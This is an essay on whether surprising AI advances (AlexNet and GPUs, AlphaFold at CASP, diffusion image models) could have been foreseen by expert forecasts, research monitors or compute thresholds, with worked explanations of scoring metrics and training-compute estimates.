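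The timing fits the hardware explanation less well. By Hooker's own account, researchers were running neural networks on graphics chips between 2004 and 2006, at least six years before AlexNet. In the meantime, researchers gained the ImageNet collection in 2009 and better ways to train deep networks, including dropout in 2012. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* attributes the successes of the early 2010s to the combination of more data, more computing capacity and better algorithms. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that without cropped and mirrored copies of the training pictures, their network memorised so much that they would have had to use a much smaller one, a problem that faster chips alone would not have solved.

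Hardware also can't explain why researchers ignored neural networks on tasks that ordinary computers could handle. In 2003 Simard and colleagues had the best published result on handwritten digits and still had to argue that networks deserved attention. Part of the neglect came from networks' poor reputation and the effort of writing a working program before good software existed. Hooker counts software as part of the "hardware lottery", which makes her explanation more complete but harder to prove wrong.

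The claim that the winner was not the better idea is hard to test because, as Hooker admits, nobody can easily say how a method would have done on different hardware. In 2011 the Amsterdam team trained an SVM on a GPU, so the older approach had access to the same kind of chip. Its error in the classification contest was 31.0%. Perhaps GPUs suit networks better than SVMs, as Hooker would expect. Or perhaps networks can turn extra computation into accuracy in a way that a classifier with fixed, hand-designed features cannot, which would be an advantage of the idea itself. The hardware explains why networks won around 2012 rather than in 1995 much better than it explains why they won at all.

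Hooker's argument applies more clearly to ideas that people neglect now. Her example is capsule networks, an alternative design for vision published in 2017, which run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for standard networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about language models, since today's chips suit transformers and may hold back text diffusion, a different way of generating text. Designing a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million, by Hooker's figures. A method that needed its own chips would therefore be expensive to develop and fairly easy to notice, unlike AlexNet, which ran on graphics cards that were already on sale.

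## AlphaFold and protein structure prediction

DeepMind was new to structural biology when it first entered the field's main prediction contest in 2018, but its method, deep learning, was already the dominant approach in AI. Anyone watching for well-funded AI laboratories moving into other sciences could have noticed DeepMind's entry two years before AlphaFold 2's breakthrough.

### A blind test for predicted shapes

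A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds. Biologists call each link a residue. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The order of the amino acids, called the sequence, is easy to obtain from the genes, but working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that around 100,000 different proteins had a known structure, compared with billions of known sequences. Researchers had been trying to predict the shape from the sequence for more than 50 years.

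Since 1994, researchers have tested their structure prediction methods every two years in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Laboratories give the organisers the sequences of proteins whose structures they have just solved, or are about to solve, but have not made public, so contestants cannot tune their methods to the answers. Research groups typically have three weeks to submit predictions, and automatic servers have 72 hours. The assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures without knowing who submitted them, according to the organisers' overview of the 2018 round (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*).

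CASP's main score is GDT_TS. The assessors lay the predicted chain over the real one and count how many residues end up close to where they should be:

GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) ÷ 4

P1 is the percentage of residues within 1 ångström (Å) of their correct position, and P2, P4 and P8 are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 Å. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, somewhat less than the width of a carbon atom. If 60% of a model's residues are within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 95% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the model scores about 84.

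A random guess scores 20 to 30. Above 50, the overall fold is usually right, and above about 75, so are many of the details. Above 90, the remaining differences are about as small as the errors in the experiments. An easy target has a related protein whose structure is already known, which a modeller can adapt. Hard targets have no detectable relative of this kind, and the best scores on them were much lower until 2018.

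### Inferring contacts from related sequences

One way to predict a protein's structure is to simulate the physical forces on the chain, but the calculation is impractical for even moderately large proteins. Another is to compare related proteins from many species. Suppose residues 12 and 80 touch in the folded protein. If a mutation makes residue 12 bulkier, the protein may stop working unless residue 80 becomes smaller, so across many species the two positions tend to change together. Researchers line up related sequences in a table, called a multiple sequence alignment, and look for columns that vary together. They infer that the residues in those columns are in contact, meaning less than 8 Å apart. With enough correct contacts, a program can work out the fold.

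The foundations of this approach date from the 1990s. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who competed in the 2018 contest, notes in *AlphaFold at CASP13* (2019) that the approach's inventors could test it only in simulation, because biologists had not yet sequenced large enough families of proteins. His forecasts are the best record of what specialists expected.

Indirect links also produced false predictions. If residue 12 touches 80 and 80 touches 140, then 12 and 140 will vary together even though they never touch. For years, only about 20% of the most confident long-range predictions in CASP were correct. The figure reached 47% in 2016, mainly because researchers had adopted statistical methods that separate direct links from indirect ones.

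Deep learning arrived at about the same time. Jinbo Xu's group in Chicago treated the contact map as an image in which each pixel stands for a pair of residues. They analysed it with a residual network, the design that had won Microsoft the 2015 ImageNet contest. In *Accurate De Novo Prediction of Protein Contact Map by Ultra-Deep Learning Model*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2017) tested the method on 579 proteins. The contacts it predicted led to the correct fold for 203 of them, against 79 for the best earlier method. An unfinished version had already scored highest for contacts on the hard targets in the 2016 protein structure prediction contest. By 2018 several groups were using deep networks, and the share of predicted contacts that were correct had risen to 70%.

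### What AlphaFold added in 2018

A contact is a yes-or-no matter, but a distance gives more information. DeepMind's first AlphaFold used a deep network, similar in structure to those for image recognition, to estimate how likely each pair of residues was to be at each of many distances. The team then turned these probabilities into a penalty for any proposed shape:

penalty = − Σ log P(d)

Here d is the distance between two residues in the proposed shape, P(d) is the probability the network gave to that distance, and the sum runs over all pairs. If the network gives a pair a 40% chance of being 6 Å apart and a 1% chance of being 15 Å apart, placing the pair 6 Å apart adds 0.9 to the penalty, and placing it 15 Å apart adds 4.6. A program starts from a rough shape and adjusts the angles along the chain in small steps, each of which lowers the total penalty. The full version also corrected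 for distances that are common in all proteins and added a term to stop atoms from overlapping.

Senior, Evans and colleagues (2020) report in *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* that AlphaFold produced accurate structures for 24 of the 43 domains that had no readily usable template, compared with 14 for the next best method. A domain is a part of a protein that folds more or less on its own.

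Much of this came from the existing field of protein structure prediction. Xu's group had independently begun to predict distances and published the idea a few weeks before the results came out. Some researchers expected Xu to win. DeepMind also had help from David Jones of University College London, a co-author of the paper who had been publishing on structure prediction since at least 2001.

AlQuraishi attributed about half of AlphaFold's gain to simple ideas and half to network engineering. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, a blog post from just after the contest, he wrote that most groups fed their contacts into complicated folding programs and had trouble seeing that step as unnecessary. DeepMind's team began the same way and discovered only halfway through the contest that simply minimising the penalty worked just as well.

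### How AlphaFold 2 worked

DeepMind built a completely different system, AlphaFold 2, for the 2020 contest. The first AlphaFold and its rivals had reduced the alignment to statistics about pairs of positions before passing it to the network, which discards any pattern involving three or more positions. AlphaFold 2 takes in the aligned sequences themselves, along with the structures of a few related proteins where they exist.

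The network updates two tables through a series of 48 processing blocks. One table has a row for each related sequence and a column for each residue. The other has an entry for every pair of residues that represents how they are related in space. Each table influences the other in every block.

Many of these updates use attention, the operation transformers depend on. To update one entry, the network calculates a weight for every other entry in the same row or column, then adds in their contents in proportion to those weights. Training determines how the network calculates the weights, so it can learn to ignore sequences that aren't useful for a particular protein.

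The pair table also has to describe a structure that could exist in three dimensions. If residues A and B are 5 Å apart and B and C are 4 Å apart, then A and C can be at most 9 Å apart. Separate guesses about each pair can easily break this rule. Each block therefore updates the entry for A and C using the entries for A and B and for B and C, and does the same for every other set of three residues.

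The last part of the network, the structure module, treats each residue as an unattached rigid piece with its own position and orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module moves and turns them until they form a protein. The whole network then runs again with its own output as an extra input, for four passes in total. It also estimates how accurate each part of its prediction is.

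DeepMind trained all these stages together. In the 2018 system, the network learned to predict distances and a separate procedure built the shape, so the network could not learn from errors in the shape. In AlphaFold 2, backpropagation carries the error in the final atom positions back through every stage, including those that process the alignment. Training took about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips.

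The team had relatively few solved structures to learn from, so they used a trained network to predict the structures of about 350,000 other sequences and kept the high-confidence predictions. They then trained a new network on a mixture of those predictions and the solved structures. When Jumper and colleagues removed parts of the system to measure their effect, they found that many different mechanisms contributed to its accuracy.

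Weaker systems had already been trained from input to final structure. *3 = 1 + 2*, a commentary on the history of these methods, identifies AlQuraishi's own network as the first. That network used much less evolutionary information than its rivals and did poorly in the 2018 contest. CASP's software rejected its raw predictions because some of the angles were physically impossible. Someone who read about the idea two years early could reasonably have concluded that it didn't work well.

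### How far it beat expectations

AlphaFold 2's median score at CASP14 in 2020 was 92.4. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, written the week after the conference, AlQuraishi reports that AlphaFold 2 did best on 88 of 97 targets. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in the organisers' overview, found only four targets on which another group scored higher. The two counts are consistent if DeepMind had no scored prediction for the other five. In *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report results for 92 domains, 58 of which scored above 90.

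The organisers rated the 2020 targets as harder than those of the previous few contests, so easy targets can't explain AlphaFold's accuracy. AlQuraishi found only five predictions that scored below 70. Three were of proteins whose shape depends on their neighbours in a larger complex. The other two were of structures that laboratories had determined by nuclear magnetic resonance, and for one of these the best predictions fitted the raw data better than the laboratory's own structure did. AlphaFold was also accurate outside CASP, with a median backbone error of about 1.5 Å on 3,144 protein chains that had no close relative in the training data.

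AlQuraishi had recorded his expectations after the 2018 contest, and described them again in 2020:

| What he expected | Where he wrote it | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| A mean of about 85 on hard targets, if the recent trend continued | Blog post, 2018 | 2022 |
| The same, as "conceivable" | Journal letter, 2019 | About 2024 |
| A median between 70 and 90 | Blog post, 2020, restating the 2018 forecast | 2022 |
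| Above 90 for most targets | Blog post, 2020, from memory | Late 2020s |

The size of the surprise depends on which row one uses. The organisers' trend line for the best 2020 models falls to about 85 at the hardest targets, so AlQuraishi's written forecasts came true roughly two to four years early. Measured against the last row, the result came about eight years early. He admits that he never wrote that expectation down in 2018, so it is weaker evidence, but it concerns the more important achievement of getting the details right as well as the general shape.

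There is other evidence that specialists thought this accuracy was far off. In 2008 the organisers added a category for refining rough models because they assumed that only physics-based methods could get from a roughly correct shape to atomic accuracy. AlphaFold 2 reached atomic accuracy directly, and no refined model in 2020 came close. AlQuraishi had also thought such accuracy might be impossible without simulating the physics.

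His 2018 forecast already took account of AlphaFold. He estimated that the top score rose about 1.8 times as much as usual that year, and he projected that pace forward. He also suspected that people had become too optimistic, since "a DeepMind joins the field for the first time only once". When he heard in 2020 that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he guessed a median of around 80.

Some people called AlphaFold 2 the "ImageNet moment" of protein science. AlQuraishi thought Xu's 2016 work fitted that description better because it was the first to show deep learning making a real difference to structure prediction. He compared AlphaFold 2 to achieving 2020's ImageNet accuracies back in 2012.

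On that reading, Xu's work gave about four years of warning and DeepMind's first entry gave two. The size of the advance in 2020 was still a surprise, though the method and the company were not. AlQuraishi knew the literature and had competed against DeepMind, yet he greatly underestimated it. He explains this by the difference between engineering and science. Competent engineers usually know which pieces a solution needs, even if assembling them will take years. In an unsolved scientific problem, nobody knows how to reach the answer, so it may be a year or a century away. If he is right, a regulator who hires the best specialists in a field will learn where to look for advances but won't get reliable dates for them.

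AlphaFold 2 also solved a narrower problem than some headlines implied. It predicted the shapes of single proteins. It could not show how a chain moves as it folds, and it was much less accurate for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives. AlQuraishi thought complexes of several proteins would be easier to solve than the original problem, but he expected the folding process to remain a mystery for some time.

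### Why a newcomer did it

In 2018 dozens of university groups, with perhaps a few hundred researchers, lost to a DeepMind team of about ten, a result AlQuraishi called "a serious indictment of academic science". He mainly blamed secrecy. Groups withheld their discoveries until each contest was over, so they effectively learned from each other only once every two years. AlQuraishi thought Xu and Yang Zhang's group, which came second, might have rivalled AlphaFold if they had worked together, because Xu had the better distance predictions and Zhang's group had the better folding program. Universities also employed few professional software engineers, while DeepMind had many.

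After the 2020 contest he put more weight on how DeepMind organised its work. Its researchers stayed in their jobs for years and had little administration to do. Their conference summary of AlphaFold 2 listed 18 joint first authors. A university group would struggle to share credit that widely, because students and junior researchers need results of their own and soon move on. He also insisted that the particular people mattered, and that a different team at DeepMind might well have failed.

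The evidence is mixed for a more obvious explanation, that DeepMind had more money. Kryshtafovych and colleagues were unsure whether the computing was beyond an ordinary academic group. They suspected that the other contestants together had far more people and computing power than DeepMind, but were divided into many competing teams, as American research funding encourages.

Later events also suggest that money was not decisive. By 2020 other groups had overtaken the first AlphaFold, and free public servers roughly matched it. After DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, David Baker's university group tested networks based on related ideas. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* reports that the best of them approached DeepMind's accuracy, and the group made it available to other scientists. Baker's team had the advantage of knowing that a solution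 existed and roughly what it looked like, but a group that needed only those hints probably already had most of the necessary resources.

Christiano attributed AlphaGo's jump to a large laboratory entering an uncrowded field, and AlphaFold partly fits that pattern. But protein structure prediction was a central problem of biochemistry with a much larger research community than computer Go, so it would have seemed crowded to anyone counting researchers. If the groups in a field are small and keep their results to themselves, they may search no more thoroughly than a much smaller community would.

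AlQuraishi was harsher about drug companies. Some had private collections of protein structures that rivalled the public archive for certain protein families, yet they spent almost nothing on predicting structures. He compared AlphaFold's success to a drug company entering the ImageNet contest and beating every technology firm.

His later post contains a partial excuse for the companies. In 2020 he expected AlphaFold 2 to make little difference to drug discovery in the short term. Most of the cost of a new drug comes at later stages, and designing a small molecule often requires more precision than AlphaFold 2 offered, as well as knowledge of the protein's shape when the drug is attached. He thought the companies should have invested anyway, because basic research attracts talented people. Google had that motive for funding DeepMind. A drug company that judged the work by its immediate return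 could reasonably have decided against investing.

The problem also suited DeepMind unusually well. AlQuraishi lists what the company seemed to look for: a clear measure of success, plenty of representative data, a challenge that lay mainly in machine learning, and the prospect of publicity. Protein prediction had a public archive of structures, built by experimental scientists over decades, and a leaderboard every two years. DeepMind needed no biology laboratory to compete. A regulator could use the same features to guess which other sciences an AI company might enter next, but not how fast it would succeed.

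### What the contest could and could not detect

CASP showed how good AlphaFold 2 was as soon as the assessors released the scores. Nobody had to understand the method or trust DeepMind's account of it, because the contest measured only whether the predicted protein shapes were right. The same test would have worked for a system based on physics or an unfamiliar algorithm.

Experts were much worse at recognising the best system before the protein structures were known. Earlier in 2020, the CASP community had pooled its predictions for ten Covid-19 virus proteins with unknown structures and used its members' programs to estimate which models were most accurate. When laboratories later solved two of the structures, AlphaFold's models proved by far the best. Only one program had ranked an AlphaFold model first, and for only one protein. Some of these programs score models more highly if they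 resemble the others, so they would tend to underrate a system that was right when everyone else was wrong, as happens in any surprise from outside the dominant approach.

The contest revealed little about how AlphaFold 2 worked, so specialists had to guess. In 2018 DeepMind gave two talks detailed enough for other groups to start reproducing its method. Its 2020 talk, by AlQuraishi's account, "barely resembled a methods talk", and the organisers agreed that it fell short of what they expect. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that a prediction took 5 to 40 graphics chips and hours to days. This puzzled AlQuraishi, because nothing he knew of the design seemed to need so much computing. DeepMind published the full method in July 2021 and also released the code. A later configuration takes about a minute per model on a single chip for a protein of 384 residues, not counting the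 search for related sequences. Anyone who had relied on the talk would have greatly overestimated how hard it would be for others to use the system.

The organisers doubted that the delay did much harm, since rivals had overtaken the first AlphaFold without seeing its code. But for more than half a year after learning what AlphaFold 2 could do, outsiders could not examine how it worked.

CASP's ability to reveal the advance also depended on DeepMind choosing to take part. AlQuraishi had expected typical errors of about 4 Å by 2022, and he noted that the second-best group in 2020 was roughly on course for that. If DeepMind had not entered AlphaFold 2, the contest would have shown the field advancing at about the pace he had predicted.

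## Diffusion models and image generation

Unlike AlphaFold 2, diffusion models were public from the start. Four researchers published the method at a major conference in 2015 and released their code. Nobody used the method to make pictures as good as those from the leading approach until five years later.

### Two networks in competition

In the late 2010s the dominant approach to image generation was the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014). A GAN has two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The discriminator receives both real and generated pictures and estimates the probability that each one is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two kinds apart, and adjusts the generator so that the discriminator gives its pictures a higher probability of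 being real.

For any picture x, the best possible discriminator gives the probability

D(x) = p_real(x) ÷ (p_real(x) + p_generated(x))

Here p_real and p_generated measure how common a given kind of picture is among the real pictures and among the generated ones. If it is three times as common among the real pictures, the discriminator gives it a 75% chance of being real. If the generator reproduces the real mixture exactly, every picture gets 50% and the generator has nothing left to correct.

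Training often fails to reach that point, because each network has to adapt to another that keeps changing. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) notes that GANs often collapse during training unless researchers choose the settings carefully. GANs also tend to produce too little variety. Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* gives the example of a GAN that learns from pictures of many animals but generates only dogs. If the discriminator rates pictures one at a time, a generator that makes convincing dogs can do well without producing any other animal.

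Researchers tolerated these faults because GANs produced the most realistic images available and generated each one in a single pass through the network.

### How diffusion works

To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to real pictures, and a neural network learns to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove it a little at a time.

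The version that made the method successful comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Each step of adding noise changes a pixel as follows:

x_t = √(1 − β_t) × x_(t−1) + √β_t × ε

Here x_(t−1) is the pixel's value before step t, and x_t is its value after it. The noise ε is a random number from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and β_t sets how much of it to add. The first factor shrinks the old value slightly, which stops the numbers from growing. Ho and his colleagues used 1,000 steps and raised β_t steadily from 0.0001 to 0.02.

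Take a fairly bright pixel, with a value of 204 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. On the scale from −1 to 1 that the team used, its value is 0.6. If the random number is 0.5, the first step gives

√0.9999 × 0.6 + √0.0001 × 0.5 ≈ 0.605

Many small doses of this noise are equivalent to one larger dose, so the program can jump straight to any step without calculating the ones before it. For step 207, the combined factors are about 0.8 for the original pixel and 0.6 for the noise:

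x_207 ≈ 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.78

By step 1,000 the factor for the original pixel is only about 0.006, so almost nothing of the picture remains.

The network receives the noisy picture and the step number, and estimates the noise in every pixel. Training minimises the average squared error:

error = average of (ε − estimated ε)²

If the network estimates 0.3 for this pixel when the true noise is 0.5, the squared error is 0.04. From the value 0.78 alone, the network could infer little about how much of it is noise, but it also uses the surrounding pixels. A bright dot in a smooth dark sky, for example, is probably noise.

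To generate a picture, the program fills every pixel with random noise and works backwards from step 1,000. At each step it subtracts a small part of the estimated noise (about 1% at step 207) and adds a little fresh noise, so different runs produce different pictures. Small steps matter because undoing a little added bell-curve noise also involves a bell curve, and the network only has to find its centre.

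This avoids both main faults of GANs. The network has a fixed target instead of a changing opponent, so training is much more stable. Every training picture also contributes to the error, so a model that failed to learn cats would do badly whenever it had to remove noise from a picture of one. But generating pictures is slow, because the program must run the network up to 1,000 times for each one.

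### The 2015 version

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein developed the original diffusion method as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford with a side interest in the physics of systems out of equilibrium. A drop of ink spreading through water goes from a complicated arrangement to a simple, even one, and the mathematics also works in reverse if the steps are small enough. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss et al., 2015) applied this idea to pictures. The project was small, with four authors from Stanford and Berkeley. Sohl-Dickstein's own funding came from the US Office of Naval Research and Khan Academy, an educational charity.

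The first results were mixed. The method set a record on "dead leaves", a set of artificial pictures made of overlapping circles. On handwritten digits it scored 317 bits on a measure of how well the generated digits matched real ones, compared with 325 for a GAN and 349 for the training data. Its pictures of real objects were poor. Sohl-Dickstein told Quanta Magazine that one of the first was a coloured blob that looked like a truck if you squinted. He was excited because it had more structure than anything he had produced before, but he said others didn't seem to share his excitement: "I don't think at the time this was seen as exciting."

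At least one outsider, the machine-learning researcher Ferenc Huszár, was impressed. In a blog post written during the conference, *Unsupervised Learning by Inverting Diffusion Processes* (Huszar, 2015), he called the paper one of his favourites there. He also criticised the model because every layer had to be as large as the picture. He suggested combining diffusion with an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it. Stable Diffusion later used a similar combination.

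By March 2017 Sohl-Dickstein was working at Google Brain, one of the largest AI research groups in the world, and still presenting his diffusion method, as slides by Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2017) show. Google employed him for about three years before anyone showed that diffusion could match GANs.

### The same idea from another direction

Yang Song, a doctoral student at Stanford, arrived at a related method in 2019. He was trying to train networks to estimate a "score", the direction in which to change a picture's pixels to make it more probable. At first his method could not even produce decent handwritten digits. One reason was that the program started from random noise, which looks nothing like the training pictures, so the network had not been trained to estimate the score there.

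Adding noise to the training pictures solved this problem by giving the network examples between pure noise and a clean picture. *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (Song and Ermon, 2019) used ten levels of noise and took 100 small steps at each. Removing noise makes a picture more probable, so estimating the direction toward more probable pictures is almost the same task as estimating the noise.

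Song told Quanta Magazine, "I was not aware of diffusion models at all." After the paper appeared, Sohl-Dickstein emailed him to point out the connection. Song recalls in his blog post on the same work that the connection seemed superficial even then, because the two methods used different training objectives and different ways of generating pictures.

By this time researchers had a common measure of picture quality, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which dates from 2017. An image-recognition network converts real and generated pictures into lists of features, and FID compares the averages and spreads of the two sets. With a single feature, the formula would be

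FID = (difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

A lower FID is better. If real and generated pictures both had an average of 5, but the standard deviation was 2 for the real pictures and 1 for the generated ones, FID would be 1. The measure penalises the lack of variety even though the averages match. Scores can be compared only when they are calculated on the same set of pictures, and they are an imperfect guide to what people prefer.

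Song and his adviser, Stefano Ermon, tested their model on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. Its FID was 25.32, compared with 21.7 for SNGAN, a GAN from 2018. Their model set a record on an older measure, the Inception score, among models that didn't use category labels.

### Overtaking GANs

In 2020 Jonathan Ho, who had just finished his doctorate at Berkeley, combined the two lines of work. He and his colleagues proved that if the network predicts the right quantity, training a diffusion model is closely equivalent to training Song's model. They also used a more modern network than the 2015 team had. On CIFAR-10 their model reached an FID of 3.17, slightly better than any GAN in their comparison that did not use labels.

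Much of the gain came from simplifying the training objective, which required no extra resources. When the team trained a model to predict noise using the original objective, which follows more directly from probability theory, its FID was 13.51. With plain squared error, it was 3.17. The original objective puts great weight on removing tiny amounts of noise, which hardly affects how a picture looks, while the simpler one gives relatively more weight to harder cases.

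NeurIPS reviewers liked *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) but had doubts about the method. One worried that 1,000 steps might be too slow for practical use, and another could not tell what advantages diffusion had over GANs. NeurIPS's summary of the reviews included the question of whether the very low FID might mean that the model had memorised its training pictures. Its FID was 5.24 when measured against pictures it had not trained on, which was still better than many published results. But on larger pictures of bedrooms, a GAN did better, with an FID of 2.35 compared with the diffusion model's 4.9.

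The next year Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol, both at OpenAI, used diffusion models to beat GANs on larger and more varied pictures. They suspected that GANs led partly because researchers had spent years refining GAN designs, so they tested many network designs for diffusion. They also added guidance, in which a separate classifier estimates how likely a noisy picture is to show, say, a corgi, and each step shifts the pixels to raise that probability.

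On ImageNet pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, guidance lowered the diffusion model's FID (lower is better) from 10.94 to 4.59, compared with 6.95 for BigGAN-deep, the leading GAN in the comparison. Guidance also reduced the model's score for how much of the real pictures' variety it covered, from 0.63 to 0.52, but BigGAN-deep scored only 0.28. Making the guidance ten times as strong raised the FID to 9.11 because the pictures became too similar.

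| Year | Diffusion or related model | Test pictures | Its FID | FID of a leading GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues | Several sets | FID did not yet exist | FID did not yet exist |
| 2019 | Song and Ermon | CIFAR-10 | 25.32 | 21.7 |
| 2020 | Ho and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 3.17 | 3.26 |
| 2021 | Song and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.20 | 2.92 |
| 2021 | Dhariwal and Nichol | ImageNet, 256 × 256 | 4.59 | 6.95 |

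Diffusion models improved eightfold on CIFAR-10 in about a year, but GANs had also improved nearly sevenfold since 2018. When diffusion took the lead, its score was only 0.09 better. Anyone plotting the best score each year would have seen no jump, even though a neglected method had just overtaken the dominant one. At first the only surprise was which method had won, and diffusion's capabilities became surprising only when people started to build on it.

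GANs had not reached their limit either. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023) found that a later GAN, StyleGAN-XL, was faster than a diffusion model with four times as many parameters and produced comparable results. The more important advantage of diffusion models was that they were easier to train on large, varied collections of pictures and to adapt to new tasks.

### Pictures from text

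The most important new task was drawing what a user describes. In 2021 Ho, by then working with Tim Salimans of Google, and several other teams showed how to steer diffusion with information from a language model. One common technique runs the network twice at each step, once with the user's description and once without it, and exaggerates the difference:

estimate used = (1 + w) × estimate with text − w × estimate without text

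If the two estimates for a pixel are 0.5 and 0.3, and w is 2, the program uses 0.9. A larger w makes the picture follow the text more closely but reduces variety.

OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and Google's Imagen both used diffusion in 2022. A university group in Munich and the company Runway developed Stable Diffusion. Another company, Stability AI, paid for the training run, which used far less compute than the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold. The developers first compressed each picture with an autoencoder. *The Math of Noise*, KubeDojo's history of diffusion, gives dimensions that work out to 786,432 numbers for a 512 by 512 colour picture and 16,384 for the compressed version, so each diffusion step had 48 times fewer numbers to process. The model could run on a single consumer graphics card, and Stability AI released it publicly on 22 August 2022.

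Ho, whose work did much to make this possible, told Quanta Magazine, "I'm not going to pretend I saw all this coming." *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu et al., 2024) lists uses of diffusion beyond images, in video, protein and material design, and weather forecasting, and other researchers have applied it to text. An official who had filed diffusion under image generation in 2020 would have anticipated its first success but missed these other uses.

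### Could a monitor have picked it out?

A public body looking for neglected methods in 2016 could easily have found the diffusion paper, but it would have had little reason to prefer diffusion to its rivals. Sohl-Dickstein and his colleagues discussed about a dozen related ways to generate data. One of them, the generative stochastic network, scored 309 bits on handwritten digits, only eight behind diffusion, and never became a leading way to make pictures. On CIFAR-10, the reported results favoured Gated PixelCNN, a different kind of model from 2016. Ho and colleagues list it at 3.03 bits per colour value and the 2015 diffusion model at up to 5.4, on a measure where lower is better.

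The monitor could instead have looked for methods that avoided the known faults of GANs. Diffusion would have qualified because it trained stably and covered the full variety of its data, but so would several other families of models that were producing better results, including the one Gated PixelCNN belongs to. In 2016, a careful monitor could reasonably have done no more than put diffusion on a list of perhaps six methods to check again.

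By 2019 much more evidence was available. Two people had come close to matching GANs, which many groups had spent years improving, using a method that didn't require balancing two competing networks. NeurIPS selected their paper for an oral presentation. In NeurIPS's reviews of the paper (2019), one reviewer wrote that matching GANs without difficult training or massive computing could have a "very large" impact. A monitor that read these reviews would have had almost two years' warning before diffusion beat GANs on ImageNet, and about three before Stable Diffusion.

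A monitor would have found it harder to notice that Song had arrived at nearly the same method as Sohl-Dickstein from a different starting point. An idea is more likely to be sound when different groups reach it independently. But Song himself did not see how deep the connection went, and it was Sohl-Dickstein, the inventor of the earlier method, who pointed it out. A monitor would have needed advisers who knew the neglected literature, but most specialists know their field's dominant approach best.

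Citations would have been a poor substitute for that knowledge, because a citation count is useful as a warning only if it rises before the breakthrough. Paper Digest's *Most Influential ICML 2015 Paper* (2026) ranks the original diffusion paper third among those from its conference, but that ranking came after the breakthrough.

A more active monitor could have paid researchers to retry old methods with new networks every year or two. Ho's success suggests this might have worked, since his changes were mostly to the network and the training objective. But nobody knows how many other methods from 2015 would have taken as much effort and produced nothing, and a monitor that picked the wrong objective could have got an FID of 13.51 and dropped diffusion.

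### Students first, companies later

People who expect new approaches to need scale can cite this case as evidence. The first version was weak and public, as Christiano would predict, and the method took five years to catch up with GANs. After Ho's paper, OpenAI took only eleven months to build a model that beat GANs on ImageNet. Large companies then turned the method into products, and Song later joined OpenAI.

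People who worry about cheap, unexpected advances can also cite diffusion models as evidence. A postdoctoral researcher, a doctoral student and a recent graduate supplied the main ideas with modest resources. The largest improvement Ho's team measured from its choice of training objective required no extra computing. The big laboratories did not find the method by searching, even though one had hired its inventor.

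The record fits the first group better on timing. Diffusion models were visibly mediocre for years, and even in their fastest year they went from slightly behind the leading GANs to slightly ahead. Byrnes expects a new method to go from unimpressive to far beyond its rivals, which did not happen here. But nobody could have relied on the delay before 2020 as a safeguard, because it came mostly from a lack of interest. If somebody had made Ho's changes in 2017, the warning time would have been two years instead of five.

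The large companies' lead was also short. OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 in April 2022 and at first restricted access, partly to limit misuse. About four months later, anyone could download Stable Diffusion. The authorities therefore had much less time to prepare defences than in the example from Pilz and colleagues, where the smaller developer needed years to catch up with the larger one.

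## Would compute thresholds have caught these systems?

AlexNet, AlphaFold 2 and Stable Diffusion all used too little training compute to reach any of today's thresholds. In AlexNet's case this is weak evidence against the thresholds, because computers were much slower in 2012. AlphaFold 2 and the diffusion models are a bigger problem for compute-based rules, since they were also small compared with the largest training runs of their own time.

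### Estimating compute from hardware

The papers on AlexNet and AlphaFold 2 describe the hardware and how long it ran, which is enough for an estimate:

training compute = chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds

Chips fall short of their peak speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates in its guide *Estimation* that chips in large training runs reach 30 to 50% of their peak speed.

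AlexNet ran on two graphics cards for five to six days. Each card had a peak speed of about 1.58 trillion operations per second, and OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* assumes that they achieved a third of it:

2 × (1.58 × 10^12) × 0.33 × (5.5 × 86,400) ≈ 5 × 10^17 FLOP

OpenAI also counted the operations directly. The network went through 1.2 million pictures ninety times. Processing one picture took about 0.75 billion multiplications, each paired with an addition, and learning from a picture takes about three times as much work as processing it:

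(1.2 × 10^6) × 90 × (0.75 × 10^9) × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 FLOP

The two results agree more closely than we should expect, since OpenAI aims only to be right within a factor of two or three. The Toronto team averaged five networks to reach its 16.4% error, and training all five took about 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP. Today a single Nvidia H100 chip, running at 40% of its peak speed, could train one AlexNet in about twenty minutes.

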